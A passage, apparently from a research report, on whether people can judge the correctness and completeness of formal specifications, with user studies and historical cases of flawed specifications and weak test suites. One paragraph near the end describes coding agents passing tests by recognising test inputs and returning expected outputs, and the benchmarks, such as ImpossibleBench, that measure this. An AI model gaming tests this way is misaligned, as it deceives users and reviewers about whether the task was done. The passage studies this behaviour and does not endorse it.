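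The experiment suggests that people are only slightly able to judge how complete a postcondition is. Kaufman and colleagues compared participants' completeness ratings of correct postconditions with each postcondition's mutation score, which is the share of wrong programs it rejects. The rank correlation was 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. They conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak, accounting for only about 3% of the variation in rank. Part of the disagreement between the ratings and the scores may come from the limits of the mutation score as a measure of completeness.

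Participants also rated correct postconditions as more complete than incorrect ones, but the averages were close, at 2.66 and 2.35.

### Comments in ordinary language

An obvious remedy is to explain the assertion in English. Kaufman and colleagues showed each postcondition either alone or with one of four kinds of comment. For the correct postcondition about shared elements, which requires every returned element to be in both lists and the result to be sorted without repeats, the comments were:

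| Kind of comment | What it says |
|---|---|
| Exact | The same as the postcondition |
| Over-specified | Also requires each element to appear exactly once in each list |
| Under-specified | Omits the condition that the result has no repeats |
| Incorrect | Requires all shared elements, but neither sorting nor the absence of repeats |

The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that comments would help, but comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact. People with an exact comment took about 20 seconds longer than people without one, presumably because they compared it with the code.

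Under-specified comments appear to do harm. Participants who read them were right 54% of the time, significantly less often than those who read exact comments (p = 0.037). They were also more confident than participants who had no comment, averaging 4.25 compared with 3.99 (p = 0.005). The researchers compared several kinds of comment without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the increase in confidence, which has the lower p-value, is the firmer result. They found no comparable evidence that over-specified or incorrect comments do harm.

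Automated back-translation can produce under-specified comments, as it did in Monty's null example.

### How readers look for errors

To learn how people reach their verdicts, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more developers to think aloud. Each judged three incorrect and two correct postconditions for the five functions in the table above, always with an exact comment. The researchers identified five strategies, which participants often combined:

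- Clause comparison: matching each condition in the assertion with a part of the request or code.
- Logic walk-through: following the data through the assertion step by step.
- Positive examples: trying an input and output that the assertion accepts.
- Negative examples: trying an input and output that the assertion rejects.
- Intuition: deciding that the assertion looks right or wrong without a systematic check.

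Clause comparison works well if the error is a missing condition. The function for three numbers requires all of them to be integers, and one participant noticed at once that the incorrect postcondition omits this. Clause comparison helps less with the two close numbers, because every part of the request seems to have a counterpart in the assertion, and the reader has to notice that `x != y` compares the wrong things.

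A negative example could reveal such an error, but participants mostly used negative examples to confirm a suspicion they already had. They did so in 14 of the 18 cases where they used one and judged the assertion incorrect. Someone who suspects nothing may therefore never try a list with two equal numbers. Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgements, and seven of those 12 were wrong.

Participants got 39 of the 50 judgements right (78%), compared with about 56% expected from the survey's rates for the same functions. Having to explain their reasoning may have made them more careful, although ten participants are too few to establish this.

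In the larger experiment, people's odds of judging an assertion correctly were about twice as high when it checked a type or stated an arithmetic equation. Implications ("if this, then that") seemed to be harder to judge, but that result was borderline. Endres and colleagues had found that type checks reject few wrong programs, so some of the assertions that people judge best are also among the least informative.

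### Rules about behaviour over time

Python programmers at least know the language of these assertions, but many formal specifications use a notation that most users have never seen. Signal temporal logic, for example, describes how measured quantities, such as a robot's position, may change over time. `G[470,491](z < 1.69)` means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491. `F[473,491](y < 10.54)` means that y is below 10.54 at some point between times 473 and 491.

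Researchers often call such formulas "interpretable" and use this as an argument for systems that learn them from data. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. Three cited supporting literature from the social sciences, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 people, 49 of whom had little or no familiarity with formal methods. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to choose one of three answers:

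- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game for blue.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan satisfies it but lets blue lose.

Each person judged 30 cases and earned more for right answers. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, and always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half the specifications were valid.

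Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both when the specification was valid and when it was too weak because it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they had found one winning plan, although the question was about every possible plan. A user who approves a relation after seeing a good result on one example makes the same mistake.

The experiment also compared specifications presented as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the English text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the only difficulty. People also have to reason about all the behaviour a rule permits, and they have to do just as much of this reasoning when the rule is in English.

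Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, although there was a slight trend in that direction. All the specifications were short compared with the rules for a real robot, so the experiment can't show how well people would understand those.

### Readers with training

Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but their scores varied widely. The 13 participants most familiar with them were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. The others were slightly less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, but the difference was too small to be useful.

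In a follow-up also called *STL*, the same researchers (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tried to improve accuracy through active learning, a teaching method in which people work with the material themselves. One group had no active learning, one had it, and one had it with feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, and the groups didn't differ significantly, so the training doesn't explain why these participants did better than those in the first experiment.

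#### Studies of Z

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Hertfordshire studied how well trained readers understand Z, a specification notation based on logic and set theory. *Formal methods* (Loomes and Vinter, 1996) suggested that people make similar errors with formal descriptions and with logical statements in ordinary language. *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998) reports a series of experiments on whether they do.

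As Siu and colleagues summarise these experiments, people trained in Z did not always reason logically about its formulas. When a formula mentioned familiar things, they relied on what they already knew about those things. They also showed matching bias, a tendency to consider a case relevant because it shares terms with a rule. Suppose the rule is that if the door is closed, the light is on. Only a closed door with the light off can break it, so someone checking the rule should look at closed doors and at lights that are off. A person with matching bias looks at closed doors and at lights that are on, because the rule mentions both. Years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

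In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) tested 25 students near the end of a course on Z, who did better. In a multiple-choice test, 89% of their answers about mathematical symbols were right, as were 79% of those about implications, but this fell to 66% when one implication contained another. They did worst, at 63%, on operations whose specification doesn't cover every situation, such as an "add" operation with a precondition that excluded some cases. Readers of a generated contract with a bad precondition face the same difficulty.

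These students were studying the notation and had no time limit, but they still had trouble with nested implications, which are common in generated postconditions that distinguish several cases.

#### Linear temporal logic

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied linear temporal logic, which describes a sequence of states without measuring time. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

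The logic has four main operators. `G(x)` means that x always holds, `F(x)` that it holds at least once, and `X(x)` that it holds in the next state. `x U y` means that y eventually holds and that x holds until then. The researchers asked people to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. Most questions were about a panel with three lights. The shares of wrong answers were:

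| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

These figures give some support to having a model write the formula and a person read it, because people made far fewer errors reading than writing. But each formula was only a few symbols long, and even researchers misread about one in seven. The reading scores may also be too high, because, as Greenman and colleagues point out, somebody can translate `Red U Green` as "red is on until green is on" without knowing what the formula requires. They therefore also asked participants whether particular sequences of lights satisfied a formula.

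This formula requires green to come on at some point, but many people who answered those questions thought that red could stay on forever. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 made this mistake when translating formulas into English, as did two of the researchers.

Another common mistake is to read a formula as requiring more than it does. The formula `Red => X(X(X(Red)))` requires that if red is on in the first state, it is on again three states later. Many participants thought this rule applied from every state, not just the first, but that would need a `G` around the whole formula. This mistake is the more dangerous one for someone checking generated code, because they believe the specification rules out behaviour that it permits.

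The names of operators can mislead people too. In a version of the logic that the students used, the next-state operator was called `after`. The researchers renamed it `next_state` because they found that people misunderstood `after`, and the new name seemed to work better.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about sequences of lights to see whether these readers also tended to accept. Participants were generally right when the sequence satisfied the formula. When it did not, one of the three groups was not right significantly more often than wrong. Accuracy was higher overall than in the capture-the-flag experiment, but each question had only two possible answers and concerned one sequence rather than all possible plans.

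### Favourable ratings and wrong readings

Researchers who build tools for writing specifications often ask people to rate the specifications instead of testing whether people understand them. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a system that writes specifications for C programs and uses mutants to strengthen them. Seventeen graduate students who had learned the specification language in courses each rated 70 pairs of code and specification, without knowing where the specifications came from. The pairs covered 14 functions, each with one specification from each of four tools and one written by hand.

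The students rated from 1 to 5 how much a specification helped them understand the program, and how well it captured what the program was intended to do. The last column shows each tool's recall, which is the share of the hand-written conditions that its specifications cover, for all 50 programs in the main evaluation with GPT-5:

| Source of the specification | Helps understanding | Captures the intended behaviour | Recall |
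|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 | 16% |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 | 31% |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 | 60% |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 | 76% |
| Written by hand | 3.99 | 3.95 | 100% by definition |

The ratings clearly separate the weakest tools from the others, so they contain some information about quality. But the ratings in the last three rows didn't differ significantly, although SpecGen's specifications missed 40% of the hand-written conditions in the main evaluation. The gap may have been smaller for the 14 functions in the user study, because Ma and colleagues chose only functions for which every tool had produced a specification. Even so, the ratings can't show that the students would have noticed a missing condition. Ma and colleagues conclude that SpecSyn's specifications are "meaningful and useful for human understanding", but they didn't test anyone's understanding.

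People can rate a specification highly and still misread it, because the misreading doesn't make it seem unclear to them. Someone who thinks `x != y` refers to two different positions in the list would rate the assertion about close numbers as both clear and accurate. In the experiments, participants' confidence likewise hardly depended on whether their answers were right.

Readers also rate a specification mainly on the conditions it contains. If three clear conditions all match the program, a reader may give a high score without noticing that a fourth is missing. To notice the gap, they would have to imagine a wrong program that satisfies the other three.

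Familiar wording can also raise a rating without improving understanding, as the preference for English text in the capture-the-flag experiment shows. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer assumed that people more easily understand the styles they prefer, and asked their students to choose between several ways of writing the same specification. In one comparison, most students weren't sure what a symbol in the example meant, so their preference may have been about the symbol rather than the style. Ratings are still a reasonable way to find out which specifications people are willing to read, but not whether they will notice an error.

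Siu and colleagues propose asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a given one is, which would keep people from simply saying yes. They also suggest showing example behaviour next to each specification. For the assertion about close numbers, the list [2.0, 5.0, 2.0] with its correct answer would direct the reader to the error. They did not test either idea, although TiCoder's results suggest that examples can help people judge code.

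### How the experiments differ from real use

Kaufman and colleagues used functions of a few lines, and one assertion can largely summarise most of them. They expect people to do worse on longer code with several assertions. This is plausible, but longer code is also harder to check by reading, so a specification that people partly misunderstand could still be better than none.

The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and possibly GPT-4. Kaufman and colleagues expect their results to apply to newer models because they studied human understanding, not the models' ability. However, newer models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to find. The researchers also selected functions for which the older models had written both a correct and an incorrect postcondition, and left out trivial and very long ones. The 49% is therefore an estimate for one set of mistakes, and the figure for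 a current model's mistakes could be higher or lower.

The task also differed from that of a user who receives a specification as an explanation. Kaufman's participants were given correct code and had to find the assertions that were false of it. A user doesn't know whether the code is right, and has to decide whether a true statement about it matches what they want. Both tasks require understanding the assertion, but the user's also requires a clear idea of what the program should do.

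In all these experiments, participants judged the intent behind somebody else's request. The person who made the request knows things it doesn't mention, such as whether two equal numbers count as close, and may notice a mismatch that an outsider would miss. But that person may also read their own meaning into an ambiguous assertion and accept it more readily.

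## Cases from practice where specifications missed the intent

Expert authors and reviewers also miss errors in specifications, even in short ones written for publication. In 1969 Peter Naur described a small text-formatting problem and published a program for it with an informal proof that the program was correct. Other researchers found errors in the program and rewrote the description, and Bertrand Meyer then found faults in the new description too.

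### Naur's text-formatting problem

Meyer (2018), in *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements*, quotes Naur's description, which is a single sentence. The input is a text whose words are separated by blanks or newline characters. The program must arrange it in lines according to three rules:

1. A line may end only where the text has a blank or a newline.
2. Each line is "filled as far as possible".
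3. No line has more than MAXPOS characters.

Suppose MAXPOS is 10 and the text is "to be or not". It has 12 characters, so it needs two lines, and most readers would expect "to be or" followed by "not".

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart found seven errors in Naur's program, some minor and some serious, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a summary of a paper Meyer published in 1985. At the time, some computer scientists thought only a proof could establish that a program is correct. Goodenough and Gerhart were defending testing, and Naur's program was one of several "proved" programs in which they found mistakes.

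Gerhart and Lawrence Yelowitz describe some of these errors in a paper included as an appendix to Gerhart's *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (1976). The program collects each word in a buffer and prints it on reaching the next blank or newline. If the text ends without one, the last word stays in the buffer, so the "not" in "to be or not" is never printed. The program can also print extra blanks and line breaks at the beginning, and it doesn't explicitly provide for stopping when the text ends.

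The description doesn't specify how a text ends, or whether two blanks in a row end one word or two. It also doesn't cover words longer than MAXPOS. If MAXPOS is 10, the 13-letter word "extraordinary" can't appear without breaking the first rule or the third.

One of Naur's assertions is that a blank or newline came just before the word in the buffer. For the first word, this is true only if the text begins with a blank or newline, a condition missing from the description. Gerhart and Yelowitz concluded that the program's failure could be traced to the description.

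Ralph London later corrected one of the errors and proved several properties of the new program, in one of the earliest published attempts to prove a realistic program correct. The new program could still leave the last word in the buffer. London had proved that the program puts the right character before each word it prints, but not that it prints every word. A program that prints nothing also has the property he proved, because it has no printed words that could violate it.

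### From prose to logic and back

Goodenough and Gerhart's new description was four times as long as Naur's. Meyer considered it exceptionally careful, but in his 1985 paper he found in it six of the seven kinds of defect that he called the "seven sins of the specifier". *On formalism in specifications* gives examples of each. These four are the easiest to recognise in other specifications:

- Silence: the text leaves something undefined. It explains what a "line" is only late, in a passage about something else.
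- Overspecification: the text describes a solution instead of the problem. It explains how to handle end-of-text characters, which only some computers of the day used.
- Ambiguity: when a word is too long, the output should match the input up to the point of the error, which could mean the last acceptable letter or the end of the last acceptable word.
- Contradiction: the text treats the input first as a stream of characters and later as a sequence of words.

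Because of the ambiguity, the program's output for "an extraordinary day" with MAXPOS at 10 could be either "an" or "an extraordin" before the error message. The contradiction is less convincing. A reader who commented on the summary pointed out that the input is a sequence of characters but can also be viewed as a sequence of words, which seems right.

More prose would probably not have helped. According to Gerhart and Yelowitz, Goodenough and Gerhart concluded that nobody could state the problem fully in English without some ambiguity or excessive length.

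Meyer instead translated the problem into mathematics and the result back into English, a round trip he later named the "formal picnic". The mathematics forced him to work out when a solution exists, which is how the problem of overlong words comes to light. His final English version is half as long as Goodenough and Gerhart's. With "break character" meaning a blank or a newline, its conditions are roughly these:

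- The output differs from the input only in having a single break character wherever the input has one or more.
- Any MAXPOS + 1 consecutive characters of the output include a newline.
- The output has as few newlines as possible.
- If the input has more than MAXPOS characters in a row without a break, no such output exists. The program then handles the text up to the MAXPOS-th character of that run and reports an error.

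The first condition settles the question about two blanks in a row. It also rules out London's remaining error, since a missing word would be another difference between input and output. The last condition selects "an extraordin" over "an".

However, the third condition doesn't mean the same as Naur's second rule. There are three ways to put "to be or not" on two lines of at most 10 characters:

| Layout | Is the first line as full as possible? | Does it use the fewest newlines? |
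|---|---|---|
| "to be or", "not" | Yes | Yes |
| "to be", "or not" | No | Yes |
| "to", "be or not" | No | Yes |

Meyer's version allows all three, while the natural reading of Naur's rule allows only the first. Meyer's version is too weak if the user wants each line filled before the next one starts, but the extra freedom is harmless if the user only wants a short text or prefers lines of similar length. Both versions sound like the same requirement, and a reader would probably notice the difference only after trying an example like this one.

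Meyer recommended keeping the prose as short descriptions in ordinary language and leaving special cases and fine points to a formal specification. Another commenter on the summary thought this was dangerous, because many people will read only the prose and miss its ambiguities. Meyer's single example, which he worked out himself, shows that the method can expose a missing case but not how often it would help other people.

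### Specifications that absurd programs satisfy

Formal specifications in the research literature had errors too. Gerhart and Yelowitz give an example that James King used to demonstrate an automatic verifier. The program should set J to 0 if A is a prime number and to 1 if it isn't. The variable I holds the number by which the program is trying to divide A. The precondition was A ≥ 2, and the postcondition had two parts:

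```
if J = 0, then no k with 2 <= k < A divides A
if J = 1, then I divides A
```

A program that only sets J to 2 satisfies both parts of the postcondition, because they apply only when J is 0 or 1. Another program, which sets I to A and J to 1, reports that 7 is not prime and still satisfies the postcondition, because 7 divides 7. Gerhart and Yelowitz corrected the specification by requiring J to be 0 or 1, requiring a divisor between 2 and A − 1 when J is 1, and prohibiting changes to A.

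A warning sign was that the original program could be proved correct without using the precondition, although whether a number is prime should depend on its being at least 2. Gerhart and Yelowitz thought that somebody writing the proof by hand would probably notice this, but that someone who relied on an automatic prover and didn't inspect the proof could easily miss it.

Their other examples include these:

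| Task | Published postcondition | Absurd program that satisfies it | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort an array | The elements are in order | Set every element to 0 | The result has the same elements as the input |
| Find a key in a table | Entry I equals the key, or the key is not in the table | Write the key into the first entry | The table and the key stay the same |
| Make an N-by-N magic square | Rows, columns and main diagonals have equal sums | Fill the square with zeros | The square contains each number from 1 to N² |

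Some authors had left out a condition on purpose. It is often easier to prove separately that a sorted array is in order and that it has the same elements as the input. Gerhart and Yelowitz accept the omission if the author states that the proof covers only part of the task. Most programmers would also take for granted that a search doesn't change the table, but somebody has to build such conventions into a verifier.

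Gerhart made the magic square mistake herself when she became absorbed in a difficult proof and forgot the last condition. She and Yelowitz also heard of a professor who set the same incomplete task for a class and received a program that filled the square with zeros. The professor was furious, but the program met the assignment's stated conditions.

To catch such mistakes, they proposed the "absurd program test", in which one ignores the intended solution and looks for the shortest program that satisfies the specification. DafnyCert automates much the same idea by replacing a program with one that returns a default value such as 0. They also suggested asking a critical outsider to examine the specification, or writing it in a second form and proving that the two forms agree.

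Two programs written for the same task can also expose a gap in the task's description. Henry Ledgard published two final versions of a program for processing telegrams, with different control flow. For the input "ZZZZ HELLO DOLLY ZZZZ ZZZZ", where ZZZZ is a marker, one version prints "HELLO DOLLY" and the other prints no telegram words. Gerhart and Yelowitz couldn't tell from the description which was right.

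They came across all of these errors during their normal reading, without searching for them. Their list therefore shows that authors and reviewers missed such mistakes in well-known publications, but it doesn't show what share of published specifications contained them.

### Errors in larger verified systems

The same kind of gap occurs in much larger software. Silva and colleagues, in the introduction to their DafnyCert paper, summarise a 2017 study by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues that examined three formally verified distributed systems (software running on several computers that communicate over a network) and found faults in their specifications.

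One of the three was IronFleet, written in Dafny. It includes a replicated state machine, in which several computers process the same requests in the same order so that the service survives if one fails. When a reply gets lost, a client may send its request again. If the request is to add 100 to a bank account and the system executes it twice, the account gains 200.

IronFleet's program recognised repeated requests and carried them out only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check for repeated requests with a small patch, and the faulty program still passed verification.

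The original program handled repeated requests correctly, so testing it would not have revealed the gap. The specification was true of the program, but a reader couldn't have learned from it that repeated requests are safe. A developer or coding agent that relies on the verifier could later remove the check without any warning. Fonseca and colleagues concluded that formal verification needs ways to test specifications as well as programs.

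Silva and colleagues also mention IronSpec, which found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. In each case, an incorrect program could pass verification. These numbers don't give an error rate, because the six systems weren't a random sample and the search may have missed other bugs.

#### Wrong assumptions about the machine

Silva and colleagues also list a fault in CompCert, a verified C compiler. CompCert's proof relies on a formal description of how each type of processor executes instructions. Some instructions contain a number in a field with a fixed number of bits. The PowerPC description didn't limit the width of one such field, so it allowed numbers that don't fit in the real instruction.

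IronFleet's specification left out part of what the system should do, but the problem in CompCert was different. Its requirement that the compiled program behave like the original can be exactly what users want, but the proof assumed something false about the processor. Asking the user would not have revealed this, whereas checking the processor's manual or running the program on the actual machine could have. Barwise had this kind of error in mind when he warned against confusing a model with the machine.

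Gerhart and Yelowitz give a smaller example, from a textbook. A program searches a table of N entries for a key and continues as long as two conditions hold:

```
I <= N   and   entry I is not the key
```

If the key is not in the table, the index I eventually reaches N + 1. The first condition is then false, so the second no longer matters. But most PL/I compilers evaluated both, which made the program look up an entry that doesn't exist and fail. Gerhart and Yelowitz confirmed this on an IBM computer in December 1975. The specification was right, and so was the reasoning, assuming the computer skips the second condition when the first is false.

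The textbook used this program to persuade readers that careful reasoning is a better guide to correctness than extensive testing. A single test with a missing key would have exposed the error on most of the compilers.

### Test suites as specifications

Most software has no formal specification, and developers rely on tests to decide whether a program is acceptable. A test suite is a specification made of examples, so it can also be too strong or too weak.

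SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark in which a model must resolve a reported problem in a real software project, and its solution is checked by running tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. For example, a test might check for a function name that isn't in the request. Similarly, a test for Naur's problem that accepts only "to be or" and "not" would reject two layouts that Meyer's version allows.

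The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, and bad tests are one reason models fail. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in "Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations" that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, are broken. OpenAI has a stake in these findings because its own models are scored on such benchmarks.

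One remedy is to adapt the tests to each solution. AfterVibe, the system that rebuilds programs from descriptions, does this when a rebuilt program uses a different function name or parameter order. This avoids rejecting a program over a superficial difference, but it relies on the language model that adapts the test to identify which differences are superficial.

#### Tests that accept wrong programs

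A test suite can also be too weak. For example, if every test text ends with a newline, the tests can't reveal that Naur's program may lose the last word, because the newline makes the program print that word.

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, as four tests do for a Boolean function of two inputs. This contradicts the saying that testing can show only the presence of bugs. But they also explain that the theorem is useful only if somebody can show that the tests are reliable. For most programs, that requires knowing which inputs the program treats differently, including those the programmer overlooked.

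EvalPlus added many more tests to the HumanEval benchmark and exposed wrong programs that had passed the original tests, which were too weak to catch them. A model that writes a whole program from a request produces such programs by accident.

A coding agent that can see the tests and run them repeatedly may also pass them without doing the task. For example, it could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Benchmarks such as ImpossibleBench measure this by giving agents tests that conflict with the written task, so an agent can pass only by violating the task's instructions. Such conflicts may be rare in ordinary work, so these benchmarks can show that an agent will follow the tests instead of the request, but not how often this happens to users.

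### What current tools show their users

Some coding tools now write the requirements before the code. GitHub's Spec Kit organises the work around requirements in ordinary language. According to Lahiri, this makes it easier to trace code back to a requirement, but the requirements remain "informal and uncheckable". This is his assessment rather than a test result, and he is arguing for his own field's alternative. He works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

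A good prose description can leave out a lot. In Paltenghi and Chandra's record-deleting example, discussed under back-translation, a coding agent rebuilt the program once from the developer's summary and once from AfterVibe's description. The summary correctly explained that the new version looks for records before trying to delete them, and why. AfterVibe's prose description was much more detailed, but still under 10,000 characters for a change of more than 100,000.

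The difference in scores, 0.5 against 6, comes from a formula that combines the share of tests passed, the share of 12 behavioural checks passed, and an overall judgement of 0 or 1:

```
score = 3 × (tests passed) + 2 × (checks passed) + overall judgement
```

The program rebuilt from the summary didn't compile, so it failed both tests. It passed only 3 of the 12 checks, which gives 2 × 3/12 = 0.5.

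One failed check concerned customers' records, which are split into two lists per customer. The program should skip a customer only if *both* lists are empty. The summary didn't mention this rule, and the rebuilt program stopped as soon as *either* list was empty. If it had run, a customer with one empty list would have kept all the records in the other.

The developer wrote the summary for colleagues who could also read the code, so the low score doesn't make it a bad summary. The example comes from AfterVibe's makers, whose system took the checks from the coding session, the finished code and the summary. Paltenghi and Chandra have not yet studied whether people review the longer description more effectively than the code.

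Amazon's coding tool Kiro generates property-based tests from written requirements. A property-based test checks whether a logical relation holds for many automatically generated inputs. For Naur's problem, one property could be that no line has more than MAXPOS characters. Testing a program on thousands of random texts might reveal that it breaks this rule, but a program that prints nothing would pass every time. The user still has to notice that the properties don't require the program to print every word.

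Of these tools, 3DGen offers the strongest guarantee. It produces verified parsers from the prose of network standards by first turning the prose into a formal description of the data format, then generating the parser from that description. The proof covers only the second step. If the model misinterprets the standard, for instance by excluding the header from a length field that should include it, the parser will correctly implement the wrong format. Several organisations usually implement the same standard, so a developer can test the parser on data from other programs. For a new request to a coding assistant, there is often no other program to compare with.
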